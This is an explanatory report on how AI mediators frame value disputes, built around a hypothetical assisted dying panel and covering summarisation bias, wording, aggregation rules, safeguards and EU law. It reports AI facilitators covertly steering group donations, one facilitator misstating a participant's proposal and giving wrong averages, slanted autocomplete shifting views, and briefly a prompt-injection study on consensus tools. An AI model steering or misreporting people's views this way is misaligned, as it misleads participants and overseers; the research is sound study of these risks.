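The content of the assisted dying panel's final statement may come partly from the mediator, even if every member reads the statement the same way and knows which laws it forbids. A mediator frames a dispute by choosing the question, options, words and summaries used to present it. Even a mediator that tries hard to be neutral has to make these choices. They amount to steering when they measurably shift what the group decides, whether or not anyone intended it.

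### Setting the question

Of the panel's twelve members, five preferred the ban, two a three-month limit, three the six-month limit in the bill, and two no time limit, which were the four laws under consideration. If the mediator asks everyone to name the best law, the ban comes first with five votes. If it asks whether parliament should pass the bill, the answer is yes by seven to five, because everyone who wants some form of assisted dying would take the bill over the ban. If it asks whether the limit should be three months or six, the supporters of the ban will probably choose the narrower law, and three months would then win by seven to five. Parliament could therefore receive three different recommendations depending on the question, even though no member had changed their mind.

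The question also determines what the panel leaves out. All three versions treat the issue as a choice between laws, so a member who thinks better hospices would prevent most requests has no obvious place to say so. Asking "How should the country care for people who are dying?" would let Ruth start with hospice beds, but Daniel could then fairly complain that the bill had become one topic among many.

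Pollsters faced this problem long before AI. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, recall the sociologists' objection that public opinion is partly an artefact, because a poll demands answers to questions that somebody has framed in a particular way. A language model can accept answers in people's own words rather than from a pollster's list, but someone still has to choose the question. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a group has no collective will independent of the procedure used to find it. They therefore want people to treat the output of such systems as a compass rather than a binding decision.

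For DeepMind's 2022 study, Bakker and colleagues wrote 152 questions and had a language model generate 3,500 more in the same style. They discarded any that seemed likely to draw extremist views or discriminatory language, which left 2,922. Most of the original questions began "Should we...?" or "Should the government...?", so answering them meant judging one proposal. This is a practical way to collect training data, but it means the system learned to find agreement in disputes that the questions had already narrowed to a single policy.

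### Suggesting the words

The mediator also has to choose a name for the practice. Supporters tend to say "assisted dying" and opponents "assisted suicide", so a draft that uses either term slightly favors one side before it recommends anything. Members can object to the wording, but experiments suggest that people often accept machine-generated wording and that it can affect what they think.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an AI assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. The issues included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A survey afterwards found that the writers' attitudes had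 moved towards the assistant's position. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* puts the shift at nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and reports that it also appeared among people who had accepted none of the suggestions. Warning people about the bias did not reduce the shift. The researchers slanted the assistant on purpose, so the experiments show how much slanted wording can influence people but leave open how slanted an ordinary mediator is.

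*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that people who write with an AI assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and instead judge and develop the ideas on the screen. The Habermas Machine partly avoids this because members write their opening paragraphs alone, but in the critique round they respond to a machine-written draft. Suppose no draft mentions that patients might trust doctors less once doctors can prescribe a lethal drug. A member who would have thought of this on a blank page may instead spend the time improving a sentence about safeguards.

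People may also bring AI-written wording to the session themselves. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs on political issues. An AI model then wrote another paragraph for each of them from a numerical rating, a few bullet points or the person's full text. The writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of them, mostly in small ways. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

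About 10,000 readers then judged the writers from the paragraphs, without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. When AI had helped, readers rated the same people 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry on a 100-point scale. The distortions were smaller but still present when the AI was given a full paragraph. Most writers said they did not want AI to make their politics look more extreme, yet they approved text that did so.

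If Ruth asked a chatbot to polish her opening paragraph, the mediator would be working from a text that made her seem more certain and less angry than she is. The study also weakens one reassuring result about the Habermas Machine. Participants often said the group statement expressed their view better than their own paragraph had, but people can sincerely believe this of a text that misrepresents them to others. Among Röttger and colleagues' writers who preferred the AI's text, about half said it expressed their view better, although it gave readers a different impression of their opinions.

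### Summarising many opinions

A model can take account of everything five people have written, but a readable summary of a thousand opinions has to leave most of it out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whose views such summaries leave out. Eighteen language models summarised 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI was changing people's lives. The participants had also said whether they thought their view differed from most people's in the country. A separate program, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

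Every model represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs but was about 0.02 on AI. The tariff question asked people to take one of two sides, while the AI question was open-ended. This may have contributed to the difference, although the topics differed too. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, and most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When the researchers split the opinions at random, the two groups differed by no more than 0.002.

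The people who felt outnumbered and the people with unusual opinions were mostly different people. Those who felt outnumbered often wrote hesitantly, using phrases like "I'm not sure". Those with unusual opinions made arguments that few others made, such as that tariffs were good because they restarted public conversations about race. A summary for parliament could therefore report the right number of supporters and opponents but omit a member who opposes the bill because doctors are bad at predicting who has six months to live. The gaps are modest, and the scoring program agreed only moderately well with human raters. But the gaps contrast with the Habermas Machine's results in groups of five, where minorities got at least their proportionate weight.

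Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, looked for political slant in five models' summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original speech. If the reconstruction was empty or wrong, the summary had not represented that speaker.

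The summaries covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others, most clearly when one of the two Claude models wrote them. The slant came mainly from saying less about the other parties, since what the summaries did say about them was not noticeably less accurate. A reader could check every sentence against the record, find no mistake, and still get a slanted picture. Speakers of languages other than English also fared worse, as did people who spoke in the middle of a debate, although GPT-5 showed little of this last effect. Instructing the models to give all speakers equal attention did not correct the bias against those who spoke mid-debate.

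These were long debates among professional politicians, and some of the problems may not arise with short written opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful effect of the order in which a model received the opinions. A mediator may also have to interpret tone, and Hale and Gratch warn that language models may do this from an overly Western perspective. In a dispute between people from different cultures, a system that mistook bluntness for anger could intervene at the wrong moment and make things worse.

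### Writing the drafts

A drafting system limits a group's choice to the statements it writes. If none of the Habermas Machine's candidate statements recommends delaying the bill until the hospices have more beds, no voting rule can select that option. A member can ask for it in a critique, but only if he thinks of it.

Some evidence suggests that the options a model proposes have a political lean. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) tested a range of models by asking them for US policy recommendations and using GPT-4o mini to label each one as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Every ordinary chatbot's recommendations were mostly labelled left-leaning. Models without a chatbot's additional training leaned the same way, but generally less. A model built to be right-wing gave mostly right-leaning recommendations, so whoever runs a mediator could change its slant. However,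 the labels also came from a language model, and may reflect its own bias about where the centre lies.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that models' political lean depends on how one measures it. Barmettler gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the national parliament. The models agreed most with politicians on the left and less with those further right. But when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, their votes looked centrist and varied with the language of the question. Two of these models voted no in 83% to 94% of the referendums, and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

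A mediator based on one of those two models might favour the existing ban on assisted dying simply because the bill would change something. The same model might side with Daniel if asked in general terms whether people should control their own deaths. Testing a mediator for left-wing or right-wing bias would not reveal this bias against change, and a questionnaire about principles could wrongly suggest that the mediator would side with Daniel on the bill.

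Neither study asked models to combine the opinions of two opposing sides, and doing so could pull a draft towards the centre. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that people preferred compromise proposals made with feedback on balance, so balance seems to need deliberate effort, at least with the older model they used. But a text that matches two people's views equally well can still lean to the left of the country as a whole if both of them do.

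### Dividing money among charities

In a live discussion, an AI facilitator summarises while people are still making up their minds, so its summaries can directly affect the decision. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this with real money in two studies, reported in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. The studies had 879 participants, including a few people who took part twice. Working in groups of three, they decided how to divide $7,200 among nine charities.

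Each group considered three of the charities in each of three rounds. The members divided a budget privately, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then divided it privately again. The more closely they agreed, the more their choices counted towards the actual donations, so everyone had a reason to look for agreement.

The first study, with 204 participants, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. All three had the same short instruction to help the group reach a consensus. The second study, with 675 participants, used only Gemini. In random order, every group had one round with a facilitator that summarised, one with a facilitator that looked for problems such as hasty agreement or a silent member and usually responded with a question, and one with no facilitator. The summarising facilitator had instructions not to suggest how to divide the money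 or introduce its own ideas, and the questioning facilitator had instructions not to lead or persuade.

| Second study | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Questioning facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus score during the round (scale of 0 to 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | 3.8 points lower | 5.5 points lower |
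| Messages from participants in each discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality of participation (variance in members' messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly changed how closely groups agreed, but both changed how the groups divided the money. A loss of 5.5 points is about a sixth of the roughly 33 points each charity in a round would get from an even split. The consensus score does not reflect such a shift, because a group that agrees to give a charity 30% scores as highly as one that agrees to give it 35%.

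Participants nevertheless preferred having an AI facilitator. Many said it had made sure everyone was heard, but contributions remained about as unequal as before. Participants' own ratings, given right after each round, also show no gain in feeling heard. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". They also conclude that people trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI was steering them. Their evidence is mainly the stated preference, since satisfaction with the outcome averaged 4.5 out of 5 with and without a facilitator.

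After reading the transcripts, the researchers proposed that the facilitators steered groups by repeating what members had suggested. A proposal far from the others would normally appear only once in the chat. When a facilitator repeats it, the proposed number can become an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Suppose most of the assisted dying panel are discussing limits of three to six months, and one member mentions two years. A facilitator could accurately report that "proposals range from three months to two years", but this would make one member's suggestion an end of the range, and a limit of twelve months might then seem moderate.

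One group in the first study had to divide money between two animal charities and a charity that houses orphans. One participant proposed giving 20% to the orphans. Another had split everything between the animal charities but was happy to change. Gemini restated both proposals and pointed out that the second might leave the orphans with 0%. The first participant then offered to give the orphans nothing, Gemini put that split to the group, and within about a minute all three participants had accepted it. However, Gemini asked twice whether anyone wanted to keep some money for the orphans, and all three had favoured the animal charities from the start, so they might have reached the same result without Gemini.

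In another transcript, the facilitator, GPT-5 mini, offered a group three ready-made splits before anyone had proposed one, then kept averaging the members' replies. Near the end, a participant asked for "40-40-20" and said the 20 was for the rainforest charity, but the facilitator entered 40 for it. It then announced a combined proposal of 21% for the rainforest, 34% for children and 45% for aid to Sudan, when the correct averages were 14%, 34% and 52%. The discussion ran out of time four seconds later, and a member would have had to redo the arithmetic to catch the mistake.

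The anchoring explanation fits the finding that the facilitators shifted shares more for charities on which unassisted participants varied more, since a summary would have had more unusual proposals to repeat. But it doesn't fit well with the finding that the questioning facilitator, which summarised less, reduced the women's charity's share by more than the summarising one did. Asking people to justify their choices may have worked against causes that are harder to defend in a few typed lines. Nobody has compared facilitators that repeat unusual proposals with otherwise identical ones that don't, so anchoring is still a hypothesis.

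The shift itself also needs confirmation. Parisi and colleagues designed the studies to measure consensus, and their analysis of individual charities was exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators gave eighteen chances to find a difference by luck, although this one was strong enough (p < 0.001) to survive a standard correction for that many tests. The comparison used only the final shares, so part of the difference could have existed before the discussions began.

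The finding that AI did not improve consensus is also limited, because the median group without a facilitator already reached the maximum score of 100 after its discussion, which left little room for improvement. The studies had no human facilitator, so they cannot show whether a person would have steered the groups less. Most participants also had little personal stake in the questions. People with firm convictions might be harder to move, though a shift of a few points could matter more to them.

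### Choosing the winner

Once a group has rated the drafts, the aggregation rule determines which one becomes the group's statement. Suppose five panel members rate three drafts on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. Draft A recommends the bill with its six-month limit, B recommends another inquiry, and C recommends a three-month limit.

| | A: six months | B: inquiry | C: three months |
|---|---|---|---|
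| Member 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Member 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Member 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Member 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Member 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Average rating | **5.6** | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Lowest rating | 2 | **4** | 3 |

If the draft with the highest average rating wins, the panel recommends the six-month bill. If the draft with the best worst-case rating wins, it recommends an inquiry. If a majority vote decides between each pair of drafts, it recommends the three-month limit, because members 3, 4 and 5 prefer C to both A and B. The Habermas Machine's Schulze method would therefore also choose C.

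Averaging lets one person's enthusiasm make up for another's dislike. Four members like A so much that the fifth member's objection hardly counts. Averaging can also reward people for misreporting their views. If members 3 and 4 lowered their ratings of A from 6 to 4, its average would fall to 4.8 and their favourite, C, would win. This is one reason the Habermas Machine uses rankings instead.

The worst-case rule gives priority to whoever is least satisfied. It avoids a recommendation that member 5 clearly opposes, which seems right if a group should not speak for someone who rejects what it says. But in this example it selects a draft that nobody supports, since all five members are neutral about an inquiry. It also gives a lot of power to anyone willing to rate a draft very low.

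Majority rule gives every member the same influence and ignores how strongly they feel. Here C wins by three votes to two, even though members 1 and 2 disagree with it and rate A four points higher. Someone who thinks a group statement should have broad support could reasonably call that the wrong result.

The first two rules are opposite ends of a range. Bakker and colleagues took a formula from welfare economics in which a single number, α, sets how much extra weight the less satisfied members receive. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the ratings of the *n* members, a draft's score is

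[(*u*₁^(1−α) + *u*₂^(1−α) + ... + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, the score is the ordinary average. The formula does not work when α is exactly 1, so the score is then the *n*th root of all the ratings multiplied together. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the lowest rating. Applied to the five members' ratings, the formula gives these results:

| α | A | B | C | Winner |
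|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 5.60 | 4.00 | 5.00 | A |
| 1 (product) | 5.12 | 4.00 | 4.66 | A |
| 2 | 4.47 | 4.00 | 4.34 | A |
| 3 | 3.80 | 4.00 | 4.06 | C |
| 4 | 3.29 | 4.00 | 3.85 | B |
| No limit (lowest rating) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | B |

If an engineer changed α from 2 to 3, the panel's advice would change from a six-month limit to a three-month one, and setting it to 4 would produce a call for an inquiry. There is no mathematical way to determine the right setting, because α sets how much of the group's overall satisfaction to give up for the sake of the least satisfied member. That is the kind of value judgement that people on the panel might themselves dispute.

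The choice of rule may matter less in practice than the example implies. Bakker and colleagues had real groups rate drafts that their system had selected by the average, the product or the lowest of the members' predicted ratings. No rule's drafts were clearly best, even by that rule's own standard. The only difference too large to attribute to chance was that drafts chosen for their average rating did better with the least satisfied member than drafts chosen to please that member. The researchers suggest that choosing by the average already raised the lowest ratings. Alternatively, the drafts may have been too similar for the rule to make a difference, since they all came from one model. The panel's three drafts recommend different things to parliament, so the rule would matter there.

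### Whether a human mediator would do better

Human mediators also choose questions, forget what quiet people said and favour some words over others. Outside raters saw more of the writer's own opinion in the human mediators' statements than in the Habermas Machine's. In Bergen and Kraus' experiment, the AI's errors in predicting what the students wanted were 36% smaller than the professional mediators'. So an AI mediator's framing is a reason to reject it only if a human mediator would have done better.

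That reply is convincing for a single dispute, but less so for thousands. Human mediators lean in different directions, so their errors partly cancel out. Suppose a thousand mediators each shift their group's opinion by about five points in a random direction. The average shift would typically be less than a fifth of a point. A single AI system that shifted every group by one point in the same direction would have a much larger effect on the country, though probably nobody in any one group would notice. According to Science News, the Cornell researchers raise a similar concern about large numbers of people using the same biased writing assistant.

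Using several companies' models might not solve this. Röttger and colleagues tested Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and never found two of them significantly distorting people's opinions in opposite directions.

The Habermas Machine's developers can reply more directly that they found no significant link between how far its statements leaned towards "agree" and how far opinions moved. This is the best evidence that a drafting system doesn't have to steer people. The charity experiment doesn't contradict it, because that experiment involved live facilitators rather than drafted statements. But the developers' test could detect only a lean towards yes or no, so a set of statements on the assisted dying bill could pass it and still use Daniel's sense of "dignity" throughout.

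The test also depended on comparing groups that had received different amounts of slant, so it would miss any influence that was the same for every group. The choice of question was one such influence, because all the groups in the virtual citizens' assembly discussed the same nine questions. To measure its effect, researchers would have to give similar groups different questions about the same issue. For example, half the groups could discuss whether parliament should pass the assisted dying bill, and half could discuss how the country should care for people who are dying. All the groups would then vote on the bill.

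## What lets participants catch and refuse the mediator's framing

Researchers can detect a mediator's framing by comparing hundreds of groups, but Ruth and Daniel would have to notice it in a single session while arguing about assisted dying. Defenders of AI mediation think good safeguards would let them notice it, and would make the result legitimate even in disagreements about values. Others think some disputes need a human mediator, however many safeguards the AI has.

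### Objecting to a draft

The Habermas Machine already has one safeguard, the critique round, which works best against slanted wording and missing arguments. If a draft uses "dignity" in Daniel's sense, Ruth can object, and the next draft may drop the word. In the experiments, critiques raised the weight of minority opinions. But a member can object to an omission only after noticing it. Suppose one person in twenty would notice that no draft mentions patients' trust in their doctors. A randomly chosen group of five would include such a person 23% of the time, and a panel of twelve 46%.

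Members also need to understand the draft and put their objection into words. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project that develops AI tools for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. In the European Parliament and United Nations documents that iDem assessed, 92% to 96% of sentences needed simplifying. An AI mediator could rewrite its drafts in plainer language, but that involves framing too. A plain version of "assisted dying" might say that a doctor helps a sick person to die, or that a doctor gives a sick person a drug to kill themselves.

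A critique round also does not change the question. Ruth can tell the machine that the panel should be discussing hospices, but it will still produce another statement about the bill unless the organisers let members change the question.

### Correcting the machine's predictions

The Habermas Machine chooses which drafts to show by predicting how members would rank them, so a wrong prediction can remove a draft before anyone reads it. For example, if Ruth's opening paragraph praises hospices and warns about pressure on patients, the machine might predict that she would accept a bill with tight safeguards.

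The machine's developers suggest showing participants these predictions during the session so that they can correct them. The system could also prompt a member to clarify her preferences when its predictions are uncertain. This would catch a misreading of Ruth's position and help people who write in non-standard English, whose preferences the model may predict less accurately.

But Ruth could correct only the ranking of existing drafts, so an option missing from all of them would stay missing. Checking also takes time. Sixteen drafts of ordinary length come to about 2,000 words, and the whole process is supposed to take fifteen minutes. Few *Habermolt* users corrected their AI representatives. A system could ask each member to check only the two or three predictions that most affected the result. Members would probably use this more than a complete list.

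### Recording who disagrees

A minority report lets members who reject the group statement publish their reasons beside it. If the statement is written as "we" but omits Ruth's view, a minority report puts her view on record and lets parliament see that the panel is divided. She should write it herself, because an AI mediator that had misread her objection could repeat the mistake in its account of her dissent.

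The minority report comes at the end, after the question and the drafts have shaped the discussion. It may also miss small groups. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 people commenting on a transport plan, 200 of whom worry about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. Their comments might be summarised under "community impact" or left out. If the organisers allowed only one minority report, a larger group would probably get it.

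Weinberg recommends showing participants how the system categorised their contributions and letting them report mistakes. The 200 people could then see that the system had put their specific worry under a general heading that left out the specifics. But each person can check only their own contribution this way. Everyone might find their comment under a reasonable heading even if the summary covered one heading in three pages and another in a single line.

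### Several mediators, or none

The panel could also ask for drafts from several AI mediators with different instructions. One could use Ruth's terms, another could use Daniel's, and a third could describe the split without recommending a law. Seeing "assisted suicide" in one draft and "assisted dying" in the next would make it obvious that someone had chosen the words. Members might also spot an option that appears in only one draft. This seems the most promising safeguard against slanted wording, though researchers would need to test whether people read the drafts critically or just pick the one from their own side.

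Mediators built on the same model would share its blind spots, and different companies' models may have some in common too. If all the mediators receive the same question, they will pass on whatever slant it has. The organisers could instruct one mediator to propose a different question before the discussion starts.

A comparison group without a mediator can reveal influences that affect every mediated group in the same way. In the charity experiment, rounds without a facilitator revealed the shift in donations. But a comparison group can't show which choice of words or summary caused a shift, or reveal a slanted question that both sets of groups received. Groups without a mediator aren't neutral, because a confident speaker can frame a discussion as effectively as a machine.

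A single panel is also too small to use this safeguard. Suppose about half the participants would normally support a proposal, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a mediator that shifts support by five percentage points. They would need about 1,600 people with the mediator and 1,600 without. To detect a one-point shift, they would need about 39,000 in each condition, and more if people in the same group influenced each other. A government or company that ran thousands of sessions could run this test and publish the results, but Ruth would have to trust somebody else's test.

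### Merging statements in stages

The plan to merge statements from a hundred ten-person tables, first in clusters of ten and then all together, would let people compare the statements at each stage. If forty tables mention trust in doctors and the final statement doesn't, readers can find the stage at which it was dropped, which they couldn't do with a single summary of a thousand opinions.

Comparing the levels won't expose an assumption that every table shares, such as one built into a slanted question. The method also makes it possible to influence the result through the seating. If the majority decides at every stage, a proposal needs six people at a table, six such tables in a cluster and six such clusters, so 216 well-placed supporters out of a thousand could win. Random seating makes that extremely unlikely, and publishing a plain count of all thousand opinions beside the final statement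 would expose it.

Random seating disadvantages small minorities. If a tenth of the residents share an objection, an average table will have only one of them, and each may be outvoted. The organisers could let any table submit a dissent with its statement, which would show when a hundred people at separate tables had the same objection.

### Participants who try to tilt the result

Members can also slant the framing by exaggerating their views, agreeing beforehand to submit the same argument, or rating every rival draft as low as possible. The Habermas Machine's developers acknowledge that it relies on people being sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate it after using it repeatedly. If members could correct its predictions, they could also submit false corrections.

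Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, found that text submitted by a participant can tilt an AI-written consensus statement, especially when opinion is evenly split. Defences reduced the problem when the group leaned clearly one way. Disputes about values are often close, which is when a small tilt matters most. This is a concern for the assisted dying panel, which is split seven to five.

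Caucus mediation makes this harder to notice because members don't see what the others submit. In a meeting, Daniel would hear somebody trying to hijack the discussion and could say so. The organisers could publish the submissions without names after the session, so that members could compare them with the statement before endorsing it. Some people might then be less candid, since twelve people who know each other can often guess who wrote what. For a larger group, it may be enough to let a few members chosen by lot read all the submissions.

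### Impartiality and self-determination

Professional mediators are supposed to be impartial and to respect the parties' self-determination, meaning that the parties decide freely and with enough information whether to settle and on what terms. These standards are a useful test for an AI mediator because they apply to the whole process, not just the final text.

A human mediator shows impartiality partly by having no stake in the dispute and by disclosing anything that might suggest otherwise. An AI has no relatives who could benefit from the outcome, but the company that built it has commercial interests. If a panel on AI regulation used an AI company's mediator, there would be a clear conflict of interest. Weinberg worries more broadly that a few private companies control the tools and so decide, without any democratic mandate, which voices to surface and how to present trade-offs.

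Besides disclosure, the operator would have to test the system on many disputes and publish the results, since it can favour one side without anyone intending it to. One useful test would give the mediator seven opponents of a bill and five supporters, then reverse the numbers. The mediator would fail if it described the five opponents as "a few members with concerns" and the five supporters as "a substantial minority". As a minimum standard, Weinberg proposes that public bodies should not use AI tools unless independent tests show that they protect dissenting and unusual contributions about as well as human summarisers do.

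Self-determination requires that people be able to refuse. Members of the assisted dying panel would need to be able to reject every draft, change the question, ask for a human mediator, or leave without being counted as supporters of the final statement. They would also need to know which aggregation rule the system uses, since a different rule could produce a different recommendation from the same ratings. None of this is technically difficult. A "none of these" option adds one line to the ballot, and it would help Ruth more than a sophisticated measure of fairness would, because she can use it even if she cannot explain what is wrong with the drafts.

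Panel members also need a real option to refuse the machine's framing. If parliament has given the panel one afternoon and the machine produces a polished paragraph at four o'clock, members will feel pressure to accept it. An organiser could reduce that pressure by telling parliament from the start that the panel may report its disagreement.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that these duties can include risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a formal assessment before the system reaches the market. The list of high-risk systems includes AI that helps a judge interpret the facts or the law or apply the law to a case, and AI that does similar work in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court).

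Most mediation nevertheless falls outside the category. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026), the outcome must have legal effects for the parties. An arbitrator's award normally does, but a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation does not. Parties to a mediation can sometimes ask a court to make their agreement enforceable, so whether a mediation qualifies depends on national law and on the case.

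| Use of AI | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Suggesting how the law applies to the facts in a binding arbitration | Yes |
| Transcribing a hearing | No |
| Proposing terms for a voluntary, non-binding settlement | No |
| Recommending a party to a voter on the basis of her views | Yes |
| Influencing a referendum without being intended to | No |

The last row matters for value disputes because a system counts as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence how people vote, and the steering found in the charity experiment was unintended. If an EU country held a referendum on assisted dying, a mediator that accidentally nudged thousands of discussion groups in one direction would probably not be covered by the stricter rules. A mediator for the panel would probably not be covered either, because the panel only gives advice.

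The stricter rules do not apply yet in any case. The EU postponed them in a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, 2026), and the duties for systems on this list now start on 2 December 2027. The EU did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI, which has applied since 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). But Ruth can know that the mediator is a machine without knowing how it has framed the dispute.

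Consumers have stronger protection. The 2025 amendments to the EU's rules on consumer disputes require that parties be told when automated means influence the decision, and allow them to ask for a human to review the outcome. Their right to human review may be clearer than that of citizens whose views on life and death a machine has summarised for parliament.

### What public bodies have done

Public bodies already use AI on contested questions, mostly to organise what people have written. Weinberg describes two American examples. Engaged California, a state programme, first used AI to help process residents' views on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a bitterly disputed land-use issue. Weinberg thinks a city government could not have done this without AI.

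In both cases the AI helped officials understand opinions, which is less ambitious than drafting a statement for opponents to endorse. But the risk of framing is similar, and officials may have no ballot through which to discover that a summary is wrong. Weinberg gives an invented example in which people disagree about whether to prioritise rural clinics or urban hospitals, and the summary reports broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Neither the residents nor the organisers could easily tell that the summary had left out the disagreement.

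Weinberg finds that publicly sponsored projects still largely fail to show participants what happened to their contributions or let them correct it. Governments often lack staff who can evaluate the tools, and they routinely waive their audit rights or exercise them poorly. There are international norms for monitoring election technology, but no established international standard or certification for AI in public deliberation. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders had stronger checks, with joint reviews of the questions and drafts and a final vote on every statement. But they were a network of about a hundred people with a shared purpose, and a city with 4,000 responses would need more staff to do the same.

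### Who would agree to take part

Safeguards can help only people who take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans in February 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025). Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising content or checking facts. The researchers chose three tasks at random to describe as done by AI and described the other three as done by humans. After each description, they asked how interested the respondent would be in taking part.

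People were less willing to take part when AI did the task, and they expected the discussion to be worse. The differences were modest, about 0.15 of a standard deviation for willingness and 0.22 for expected quality. People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI showed little or no reluctance, so sceptics reacted more strongly than average.

The respondents were especially wary of AI that summarises, structures arguments or combines opinions, but they rated AI fact-checkers about as highly as human ones. This comparison of individual tasks was exploratory, but it suggests that people are most reluctant to hand over the tasks that involve the most framing, which are also the tasks an AI mediator does.

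The survey described imaginary events, and people may change their minds after trying the technology. Participants in the charity experiment preferred having an AI facilitator, and the Habermas Machine's users mostly liked the process. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply that most people who are invited won't have tried it, so their first reaction determines who comes. If sceptics stay away, the group won't represent the public, even if the organisers invited a perfect cross-section. It may also lose the members most likely to question a draft. Organisers could offer a human-run version of the same discussion, which would keep sceptics involved and let organisers compare the two, though they would need to account for people having chosen their own version.

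### When a dispute needs a person

One argument for human mediators is that people in a dispute about values want recognition as well as a good text. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that deliberation is supposed to give people a voice, and that a machine mediator may weaken their sense of being heard. The safeguards on drafts and predictions don't address this. But Ruth probably wants recognition from Daniel rather than the mediator, so this is a stronger argument for letting the two of them meet than for replacing the machine with a human who keeps them apart.

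A better argument is that somebody has to be responsible for the process. When the neighbour in Illes's example turned out to be reporting domestic violence, seeking an agreement about noise was no longer the right response. A human mediator can stop the session and get help, and others can hold that mediator to account for failing to. Developers could program an AI to hand over such cases, but it would first have to recognise them, and a frightened person may say very little in a chat window. Disputes in which one party may be in danger should therefore have a human mediator from the start. So should disputes that depend on an apology or a concession of principle, at least until experiments show that an AI can help people make these without spoiling their effect.

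The assisted dying panel is a different case, because its members are safe, nobody owes anyone an apology, and parliament can ignore its advice. An AI could reasonably draft for it if members could reject the drafts and a human chair took responsibility for the question and the final report. The Habermas Machine's developers similarly suggest having a human facilitator edit the machine's drafts before the group sees them. But the chair might edit too little. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study seldom edited the AI's versions of their own opinions, and a tired chair may take even less care with other people's. The chair could guard against this by reading the members' paragraphs and noting the main disagreements before opening the machine's draft.
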